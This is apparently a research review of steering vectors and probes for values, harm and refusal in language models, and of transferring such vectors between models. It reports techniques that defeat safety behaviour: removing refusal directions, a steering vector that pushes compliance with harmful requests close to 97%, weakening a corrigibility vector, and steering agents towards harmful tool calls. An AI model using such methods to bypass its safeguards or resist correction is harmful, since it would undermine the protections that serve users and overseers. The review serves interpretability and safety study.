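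Abootorabi and colleagues say that steering towards one value suppresses opposing ones. Their transfer scores don't quite show this, because the researchers subtract the average effect of each steered value and the average effect on each target. A negative score therefore means that the effect was lower than those averages predict, but it could still be an increase. For example, steering towards freedom of action might also make the model choose obedience more often, though by a smaller amount. This is quite possible, since every vector comes from comparing value-laden answers with neutral ones.

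### Holding a value when the prompt opposes it

An earlier method, ConVA, aims to control a model's values rather than describe their geometry. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) first note that when they asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express security, the texts that did were full of words such as "digital" and "financial", so a probe trained on them might detect finance rather than security.

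They therefore had GPT-4o write a negative version of each positive text, keeping the setting and sentence structure but reversing the value. Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts, 22 were missing from the corresponding list for the negative texts before this change, and 8 were missing afterwards.

ConVA fits a linear probe to these pairs and steers along its weight vector w. It doesn't use a fixed strength. For each activation h, it computes the smallest push that raises the probe's probability for the value to a threshold P₀:

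α = ( ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w·h − b ) / ‖w‖

If the activation is already above the threshold, α is zero. For example, let P₀ be 0.9, so that the logarithm is 2.2, and let w have length 2. For an activation with a probe score w·h + b of −1, α is (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6, while for one with a score of 3, α is zero.

A separate text classifier, called the gate, also checks whether the request is related to the value, and the model is steered only if it is. Jin and colleagues tested the gate on questions unrelated to values, taken from four subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 47.6% without steering, 45.5% with gated steering and 27.2%, close to chance, with ungated steering.

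Three human raters judged that answers produced with ConVA favoured the intended value in 79–87% of cases, compared with 47–52% for differences of means and 30–43% for asking the model to play someone with that value. The ConVA answers were also nearly always fluent.

In the test most relevant to generalisation, Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violates a value, then used ConVA to steer it towards that value. Across the ten values, ConVA succeeded about as often as it did without the opposing prompt. The experiments on summaries showed that the effect of a fixed vector depends on what the prompt already asks for. ConVA can compensate for this because an opposing prompt should lower the probe's score and so increase the steering strength.

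This is a good result for one small, old model, but role-play instructions are fairly mild opposition. A user might also get past the gate by wording a request so that the classifier misses its connection to the value. GPT-4o wrote the training texts and test questions and did most of the scoring, which may favour ConVA. Control was weaker for the value of power, and preliminary attempts to steer several values at once were less successful.

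ConVA's vectors only partly follow Schwartz's circle. Values in the same broad group tend to have similar vectors, but so do some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues report cosine similarities without subtracting an average vector, so a component common to all values might explain the similarity between opposing ones. Steering towards one value at a time worked even though the vectors didn't fully reproduce the circle.

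### Values the model has and values it is told to have

The contents of a value vector may depend on whether a model expresses the value without being asked or because a prompt tells it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of expression intrinsic and the second prompted, and ask whether both use the same mechanism.

Researchers collected about 26,000 real user queries and had models answer them with and without an instruction to hold a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers took the difference of means between the two groups in each condition. This gave an intrinsic vector from the answers without the instruction and a prompted vector from the answers with it. The two vectors had a positive cosine at all layers for every value. To test how much this overlap matters, the researchers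 removed from each vector its component along the other and steered with the remainder.

These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over ten values and five languages, on Schwartz's questionnaire and in free-form answers to it:

| Vector | Questionnaire, six-point scale | Free-form answers, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
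| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the intrinsic vector loses about three quarters of its effect and the prompted vector only about a quarter. In free-form answers, each loses about half. The two mechanisms therefore share much, but the prompted one has something extra that especially helps in answering questionnaires.

That extra part seems to be obedience. The differences between the prompted and intrinsic vectors were similar across all ten values, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.48. Han, Lim and colleagues averaged these differences and steered with the result, alongside a system prompt instructing the model to comply with harmful requests. On one set of such requests, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 27% to 89% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

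The easiest way to build a value vector is to instruct a model to hold the value, but a "benevolence" vector made this way may also make the model more willing to follow malicious instructions. The part that this prompted vector shares with an intrinsic one, built from the model's unprompted expression of the value, is a better candidate for the value itself. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shared directions for Schwartz's ten values formed a rough version of his circle, while the directions that separate prompted from intrinsic expression did not.

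In the same study, vectors built from English text also steered answers to the questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, usually with at most a moderate loss of effect. This is a stronger control for wording than paraphrasing, because a vector that only detected or promoted particular English words would presumably not steer answers in other languages.

### From abstract descriptions to decisions

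A value that guides behaviour has to apply in situations where nobody names it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BACH-V* with ten values they chose themselves, including patriotism, curiosity and courage, using six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes only on short abstract passages, such as an explanation of how patriotism unites people, in which GPT-4o had rated each word's relevance to the value from 0 to 6.

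They then applied the probes to descriptions of events and to reasoning about decisions. In one story, children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, which shows curiosity without using the word. In all six models, probes tended to give higher scores to texts about the value they were trained to detect than to texts about the others. This comparison matters because the negative training examples were sentences on unrelated subjects, such as wildflowers in a park. A probe trained on these could learn to detect abstract or moral language in general, but it would then give similar scores to texts about all ten values.

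Steering with the probe directions changed whether models judged an event relevant to a value and which of two actions they chose, but it didn't change their judgements about the abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors that steering can't easily move.

A simpler explanation, which their own results support, is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract passages. If steering adds 1 to the logit for "relevant", a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.6%. In the tests on events and decisions, the researchers had removed cases where the model was close to certain, so the remaining ones were much easier to shift. Applying the same filter to the abstract passages would show whether the contrast is real.

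The transfer from descriptions to decisions doesn't depend on this explanation. It indicates that the probes detect a meaning that abstract and concrete texts share, and that the same direction has some influence on choices. However, the choices are between two written options, and most are close.

### Moral foundations in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied a wider range of models: seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. They built difference-of-means vectors from about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation. For the main tests, they contrasted these scenarios with breaches of social convention, which are improper but not immoral. This comparison is stricter than the one in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), which uses probes that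 separate moral sentences from neutral ones. Directions found by comparing moral and neutral sentences may all share a general moral component.

Yu and colleagues tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every base model, all five vectors separated the matching posts from the comparison posts. The separation was modest, although the researchers call the foundations highly separable. The average AUROC was 0.66 in the best base model, and the median for loyalty across the base models was 0.56. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer that worked best for each foundation and model.

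Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found that the features most similar to the foundation vectors peaked at different depths in different models: around layers 15 to 19 of 32 in two Llama models, in the early and late layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and close to the end of a larger Qwen3 model. A layer chosen for one model family may therefore be a poor choice for another.

Steering with the vectors also changed the models' answers to a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the foundation changed roughly in proportion to how strongly the researchers steered towards it. Accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

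One test examined whether steering from authority towards care, two concepts in moral foundations theory, also changed models' answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire. The steering was expected to raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and the two broader groups they belong to, 76% of the changes in the 14 models were in the predicted direction, compared with about 50% expected by chance. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted. Steering transferred between the theories in many of these models, but unreliably, and in one model every change was in the wrong direction.

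The effects of instruction tuning varied by model family. It reduced the separation of all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity in Mistral-7B. Steering became weaker in the Qwen models and stronger in the smaller Llama and Mistral models. The decline that Abootorabi and colleagues saw in Qwen3.5-9B may therefore be typical of Qwen rather than a general effect of instruction tuning.

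The relations between foundations did not match the theory well. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups it with care. Sanctity was distinct from the other binding foundations in most models, while loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14. Abootorabi and colleagues found that vectors within each group were more similar than vectors from different groups, but the difference in average cosine similarity was at most about 0.1. Their version of the theory splits fairness and counts one part, proportionality, as binding, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

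### What a match with a human theory shows

Questionnaires given to humans reproduce Schwartz's circle only approximately, so the highest correlation one could reasonably expect from a model is below 1. This makes a correlation of 0.5 more impressive than it would be if the circle described people exactly. Applying the same calculation to human questionnaire data would show how much of the gap between 0.5 and 1 is due to the models.

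Language models learn from text in which people describe, defend and argue about values. Writers who praise tradition often praise obedience too, and seldom praise novelty alongside them. The training text very likely also includes accounts of Schwartz's theory and copies of the questionnaires. A model could learn the theory's circular arrangement of values from all this text, the same way it learns which cities are close to one another.

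Yu and colleagues take the separate foundations as support for the view that human morality has several dimensions rather than only one, based on harm. This seems too strong, because the models' training text comes from people who already distinguish care from loyalty in their language. The models' directions show that this distinction appears in people's writing, but they are not independent evidence about moral psychology.

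Abootorabi and colleagues compare their vectors only with the model's own raw activations. A text-encoder baseline, like the one Gilg and colleagues used for preferences, would help show whether the match with the circle is specific to the model. If the encoder matched the circle as well as a steering vector does, the match would reflect only the meaning of the texts. The vectors transfer across languages and from abstract passages to decisions, which counts against explanations based on particular words, but a good understanding of what the values mean could also explain this transfer.

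Even a perfect match between the geometry of the vectors and Schwartz's circle couldn't show what a model values. In Schwartz's theory, the circle is roughly the same for everyone, and people differ in which parts of it they prioritise. Someone who cares mainly about power and someone who cares mainly about benevolence can agree that the two conflict. Similarly, further training could completely change a model's priorities without changing the geometry of the vectors. To find those priorities, researchers have to look at which value the model chooses when two conflict.

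## Tests of harm and refusal directions

A harmful request puts two of a model's values in conflict, since helping the user could hurt someone else. A model that declines such a request has presumably judged it harmful and decided to refuse, but either step can occur without the other. A model may refuse because it doesn't know the answer, or because the prompt tells it to refuse everything. It may also recognise harm and help anyway, as it might when prompted to play a villain.

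In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal in the models they tested. This is the best-known early account, and it did not separate a harm direction from a refusal direction.

### Why ordinary datasets confound the two

Researchers usually build a refusal vector by subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. A safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers most of the harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both harm and refusal, and the vector reflects both differences. To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

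In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. The model has read the full instruction by both points. They then checked whether the activations for each mistake were closer to those for harmful requests that the model refused or to those for harmless requests that it answered.

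| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations therefore group by harm at the first token and by behaviour at the second. The grouping by behaviour may be less general, because *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* finds that, along a standard refusal direction, harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses overlap with requests it answers.

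Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second. Their slides report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. The low similarity alone is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts, because activations at a formatting token may differ from those at an ordinary word for many other reasons.

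### Telling a judgement from a reply

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't show which one represents the judgement that a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a question that a model would answer one way if it recognised harm and the opposite way if it was refusing. After a request such as one about making a cake, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

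When the model was asked whether a harmless request could do harm, adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". The same vector makes the model refuse when it simply receives the request, so it doesn't just push the model towards agreement. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". A vector with no effect would have done the same, but the researchers also give an example with a harmful request, where adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

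This is probably because the refusal direction promotes words used in refusals. When a reader questioned whether "No" counts as a refusal here, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way. They added that when the question doesn't specify the two answers, a model steered towards refusal sometimes declines to reply and sometimes still says something like "No".

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a direction linked to admitting ignorance in Qwen3-1.7B. The ten tokens it promotes most are all versions of "as", a common opening for such replies. The next is "there", the second most common opening. Valence vectors might also influence refusal partly by promoting particular words.

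### The addition and removal tests

If a direction mediates a behaviour, adding it should induce the behaviour where the model wouldn't otherwise show it, and removing it should suppress the behaviour where the model otherwise would. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary.

A direction can cause a behaviour and still fail the removal test. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two numbers in its activation reaches 1. The first number is 1 when a request is harmful, and the second is 1 when the prompt contains an instruction to refuse everything. A harmless request without that instruction gives (0,0). Adding (1,0) makes the model refuse it, so this direction passes the addition test. A harmful request with the instruction gives (1,1). Removing the first direction leaves (0,1), and the model still refuses because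 the second number is still 1.

The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma likewise passed the addition test and failed the removal test.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. In both tests, control should improve as directions are added up to that number, then level off. In the toy example that number is two, because only removing both directions stops every refusal. They tried one, two, three and five directions, and counted a steered reply as a success only if it was coherent.

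They studied two kinds of refusal. For safety refusal, they contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. For general refusal, they contrasted refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless question. They ran the removal test for general refusal on prompts that included an instruction to refuse everything, which makes a model decline harmless requests such as comparing nuclear fission with fusion.

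Safety refusal passed both tests with a single direction in both models, and further directions added little. General refusal did not pass the tests with five directions. In Llama, with one way of choosing the directions, the effect of adding them levelled off at about three, but removing them did not suppress refusal. In Qwen, removing them affected refusal but also made the replies incoherent.

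Removing the safety directions did little to stop general refusal. Some of the test prompts combined a harmful request with an instruction to refuse everything, and either one was enough to cause refusal, as in the toy example.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry. However, they took the safety directions from the end of a request, before the model replies, and the general ones from the end of a finished reply. An activation recorded after a refusal may reflect that the model has refused and contain little information about what caused the refusal. Taking both sets from the same point would show how much of the difference is due to the kind of refusal.

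### Cones of refusal directions

One direction may be enough to control safety refusal without being the only one that can. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that pass both tests in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

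r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. The weights can't be negative because opposing parts might then cancel.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly. Within the Qwen2.5 family, control weakened less in the high-dimensional cones of larger models. One possible reason is that larger models have more room for separate directions. Activations have 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter version and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

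Two directions at right angles can each be necessary for refusal even when the later layers respond to only one quantity. Suppose the toy model instead refuses when the sum of its two numbers reaches 1.5. A harmful request at (1,1) has a sum of 2. Removing either number lowers the sum to 1, which stops the refusal. Adding 1.5 to either number of a harmless request at (0,0) causes a refusal, so both directions pass both tests. A five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't imply five separate mechanisms, and it is compatible with a steering dimensionality of one.

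Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for independent mechanisms. They first showed that removing one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. They then searched for directions that don't affect each other this way. They found several, though each new one tended to have less effect, and they interpret these as distinct mechanisms. The toy model with the sum is a counterexample to that inference, because removing one of its numbers leaves the other unchanged. The search also used the same target replies for every direction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

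### Different reasons for refusing

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of these refusals concerned safety, while others concerned ambiguous questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

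Adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. At the strength reported for Gemma, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Rates this high leave little room for differences between directions, although the researchers describe a similar trade-off at lower strengths. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of request, accuracy stayed near 50%, the score for refusing everything, so steering towards refusal did not make the model better at deciding what to refuse.

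The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. One built from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it isn't human, and one built from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise finds separate directions for refusing from lack of knowledge and refusing for safety. Adding either direction increased refusals, most strongly in Llama and least in Gemma, and changed the reason the model gave.

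Removing a direction again gave a different result from adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. This result is consistent with the finding that safety directions don't control general refusal, and it doesn't depend on an instruction to refuse everything.

### Other languages

Refusal directions transfer well between languages in which a model already refuses reliably. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English requests into 13 other languages. Directions from English, German and Thai controlled refusal in most of the other languages in both tests. Directions from different languages were also nearly parallel.

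The models separated harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English. The researchers think this is why models refuse less reliably in some languages even when the refusal direction is the same. Separation can't be the whole explanation, at least as they measure it, because Llama-3.1-8B scored higher for separation in Yoruba than in German, yet refused far fewer harmful requests in Yoruba.

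Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to three languages with less training data, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding the English direction had these effects on how often the model refused harmful requests:

| Language | No steering | English direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 75% | 99% |
| Bashkir | 12% | 59% |
| Tajik | 8% | 57% |

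Directions built from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. This is unsurprising, since a contrast between harmful and harmless requests contains little refusal if the model answers nearly all the harmful ones. The choice of layer may also have mattered, because the Bashkir direction most resembled the English direction in layers later than the one Ivanova used. The measure counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a model that misunderstood a request would also appear to comply.

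### Types of harm and disguised wording

Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This makes sense if models respond to many kinds of harmful request with the same few replies. The researchers suggest the pattern could explain why training a model to accept unsafe requests in one area sometimes weakens its safety in others.

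*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports accurate probes for 55 subcategories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. The study used only ten prompts per subcategory and ten safe ones for comparison, so the probes may partly detect topic.

Disguised wording can affect a model's refusal more than its judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues found a weak refusal signal but a strong harm signal for some jailbreak prompts. A classifier based on Qwen2's own harm signal identified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, identified 17.8%. The harm signal also changed little after the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that harmfulness directions remain more consistent than refusal-related ones when a disguise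 extends over several turns.

A model may still fail to recognise disguised harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a drop in refusals could mean either that the model missed the harm or that it recognised the harm but did not refuse. The first problem calls for better safety data, and the second for repairing the link between the model's judgement and its reply. *HARC* (2026) attempts this repair by fine-tuning the model to tie its harmfulness and refusal directions together.

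### Refusal and moral judgement

Even a direction that tracks harm may carry only a small part of a model's moral judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. It used moral and neutral texts to find a three-dimensional moral subspace, then swapped the activations' components in that subspace between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping more of the subspace had a larger effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction could produce.

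Removing the refusal direction reduced OLMo's refusal rate from 25% to zero, but its moral judgement scores were nearly the same with and without the direction (0.73 and 0.75). A direction can thus control a response without encoding the judgement behind it. Strengthening such a direction makes a model refuse more often, but does not necessarily make it more averse to harm.

OLMo's refusal direction also appeared later in training than its moral subspace. The moral subspace formed before post-training, whereas the final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the base model. The valence vector in OLMo-2, by contrast, hardly changed during post-training, even as its influence on choices grew.

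The swapping result may not hold for other model families. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B did draw on broad moral content. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, refusal relied on harm, but the model's written reasoning could cause or prevent a refusal.

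## Transfer across models, families and scales

Researchers can build a working refusal direction in both OLMo and Llama, even though refusal seems to rely on a narrow harm signal in OLMo and on broader moral content in Llama. Whether this counts as transfer across models depends on what carries over. Sometimes only the method does, and the same texts and calculation give a working vector in each model. Sometimes the vector itself works unchanged in a close relative, such as a fine-tuned version of the same model. Sometimes a vector from one model works in an unrelated one after a fitted map has translated it. Evidence for one of these kinds of transfer provides little evidence for the others.

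### Why an unchanged vector needs a close relative

Checkpoints of one model usually represent the same concepts along the same directions in activation space, which is presumably why steering vectors from maze-trained models also affected models with no maze training.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives another example, with the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B. Each version generated text while showing one of ten traits, and the researchers measured how much a steering vector for the trait raised the probability of that text. On ordinary text, the loss (which falls as a text becomes more probable) dropped by 61.3% when text and vector both came from Instruct, and by 57.3% when one of them came from Think. The vectors gave no consistent benefit between model families. Transfer can also fail between models with shared ancestry, as it did when the assistant's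 preference probe was applied to the copy of Qwen that Gilg and colleagues had fine-tuned to be sadistic.

Unrelated models have no common coordinates, because they start training from different random weights. The scale of their activations can also differ. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary per dimension among texts with the same label. The average was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

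In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B without changing them. This was possible because the two models' activations have the same number of entries. Llama 3.1's vector for corrigibility lowered the probability of the corrigible answer in Llama 2 from 63.8% to 56.0%. When the researchers first translated the vector with a fitted map, it raised it to 91.4%. Of 14 unchanged vectors, 13 gave scores between 44% and 57%, although the unsteered scores ranged from 20% to 82%. If the vectors had merely had no effect on the concept, the scores would have stayed where they were, so the vectors probably disrupted the model until it was close to guessing.

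### Translating a vector with a linear map

To translate a vector from model A to model B, a researcher runs both models on the same texts and records the activations h_A and h_B. The map T and offset b are the ones that minimise

Σ ‖T h_A(x) + b − h_B(x)‖²

over the texts x. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels and

v_B = T v_A

Suppose B is a copy of A rotated by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. The earlier toy example had positive points (2,1) and (4,1), negative points (1,1) and (1,3), and the steering vector (2,−1). In B, the positive points are (−1,2) and (−1,4), and the negative points are (−1,1) and (−3,1). Their averages are (−1,3) and (−2,1), so B's own steering vector is (1,2). This is perpendicular to (2,−1), so adding A's vector to B unchanged would have no effect on the concept. If B were rotated by a half turn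 instead, A's vector would point in the opposite direction to B's own.

The offset is zero here, so two texts are enough to find T. Least squares on (1,1) → (−1,1) and (2,1) → (−1,2) gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix maps (2,−1) to (1,2), which is B's own vector. The fit did not use the labels, so in principle one map could translate vectors for every concept.

Real models aren't rotated copies of each other. The matrix T between two models with 4,096 dimensions each also has about 16.8 million entries, so it can fit a small set of texts perfectly and still be inaccurate on others.

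A probe needs a different translation. If M is the map fitted in the opposite direction, from B to A, then

w_A · h_A ≈ w_A · (M h_B) + constant = (Mᵀ w_A) · h_B + constant

and the translated probe is Mᵀ w_A. For a pure rotation both rules give the same result, but in general they don't. Suppose B multiplies A's first number by 10 and leaves the second alone. The steering vector (1,1) then becomes (10,1), while the probe (1,1) becomes (0.1,1), because the probe has to undo the stretching. The two were identical in A and are about 79 degrees apart in B.

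### Maps that have already seen the concept

Huang and colleagues fitted such maps between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in all six directions, and tested eleven concepts. These included corrigibility, survival instinct, sycophancy, refusal, fairness and happiness. The results for harmfulness were the most dramatic. This table gives the percentage of harmful replies, according to a classifier:

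| Source → target | No steering | Target's own vector | Map fitted on harmfulness texts | Map fitted on another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 → Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 90 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 96 | 38 |
| Qwen2 → Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 98 | 64 |

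In their main experiment, the researchers fitted T on the same contrasting texts that they had used to build the vector. That makes success much easier than it looks. If T fits those texts exactly, then

T v_A = mean T h_A(positive) − mean T h_A(negative) = mean h_B(positive) − mean h_B(negative) = v_B

whatever the two models have in common. An exact fit is usually possible when there are fewer texts than dimensions. The translated vector is then just B's own vector, and the experiment only shows that B's own vector works. This would explain why, for the seven concepts with difference-of-means vectors, translated and native vectors gave multiple-choice scores within about two percentage points of each other. For the other four, including harmfulness, the vector was the main axis of variation among the differences. An exact map would turn that into a weighted sum of B's own differences, which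 isn't much harder.

In the stricter test, which used maps fitted on another concept's texts, steering raised harmfulness to 51% on average, compared with 94% for matched maps. Across all concepts and measures, 22 of 108 scores with unmatched maps were worse than no steering, compared with 10 of 108 with matched ones. Huang and colleagues count fewer failures, 17 and 4, out of 216. So a map learned from one concept partly works for another, but much of the effect is lost.

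The same caveat applies to their finding that vectors from small models can steer large ones. The harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B made at most 54% of that model's own replies harmful, but up to 88% of replies from Qwen2-7B. The map between these models was also derived from texts about the concept, so the higher rate may mostly reflect how the larger model responds to a vector close to its own.

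### Maps fitted on neutral text

Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by fitting their maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on three models from different families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B), which gives twelve combinations of concept and ordered model pair. They compared vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, because otherwise a translated vector could appear better just by being applied more strongly.

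A translated probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's native probe. A translated difference of means kept 44–93% of the native steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 combinations it kept less than the probe did. Part of this gap is an artefact of the AUROC scale, because the native probes scored near 1, where a noticeably worse probe loses only a few points. When the researchers converted the scores to d′, the translated probes kept only 65–79%, which was still more than steering kept in 9 of the 12 combinations.

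Imperfect maps may explain some of the remaining loss. They accounted for 48–70% of the variance in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. A direction can also represent the same concept in both models but have less influence in one of them. The safest conclusion is that models from different families have much in common in how they represent truth and sentiment, and that directions for detecting these concepts transfer between models more easily than directions for steering them.

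Agarwal's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that translated directions succeeded 71.0% of the time across all 20 ordered pairs of five models, compared with 68.0% for native directions. The baseline was already 65.7%, and the translated directions' advantage over native ones was not statistically significant.

Most of these maps connect one layer to one layer, which may be too simple. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to learn which layers correspond, for 42 ordered pairs of seven models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier layers mostly matched earlier layers, but each layer in one model corresponded to several neighbouring layers in the other. Restricting the map to a single source layer made it worse on every retrieval measure, so using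 several layers may recover some of the steering effect lost in transfer.

### Harmful actions in larger models

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that a linear map plus an offset connects the activation spaces of models of different sizes. If such a map works from small models to large ones, developers could do the compute-intensive search for a steering vector in the small model. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to move safety interventions from smaller to larger models. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues tried the same with a direction for harmful actions.

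The scenarios give a model some tools and a harmful request, for example to filter out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. A violation is a valid tool call that advances the request, even if the model also writes a refusal. Bonás and colleagues built a direction in each small model by weighting its activations by how often it violated, and fitted the map only on harmless tool use. They then steered towards violations while a system message told the model to refuse unethical requests. These are the changes in the violation rate, in percentage points:

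| Source → target | Translated direction | Target's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B → 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B → 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The researchers chose the strength separately for each direction, and in Llama they applied the native direction at twice the strength of the translated one, so the columns aren't a clean comparison. A well-behaved model provides few violations to build a direction from, which may be why the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's own direction hardly worked. A smaller model from the same family can supply the missing examples.

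The Llama result is less convincing. Random directions changed the violation rate in the larger models by at most 1.6 points, but a direction built from shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 27.5 for the real translated direction. The increase there can't depend much on which examples were violations. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer by probe accuracy, which in this model led them to the second-to-last of 80. A vector added that late may mainly promote the tokens that begin a tool call, because so little computation remains.

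Steering away from violations, without the instruction to refuse, lowered the rate by 7.7 points in Ministral and 35.2 in Llama. The Llama effect ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points depending on which language model judged the replies. Performance on legitimate tool use changed by less than 3 points under any intervention.

### One recipe in many models

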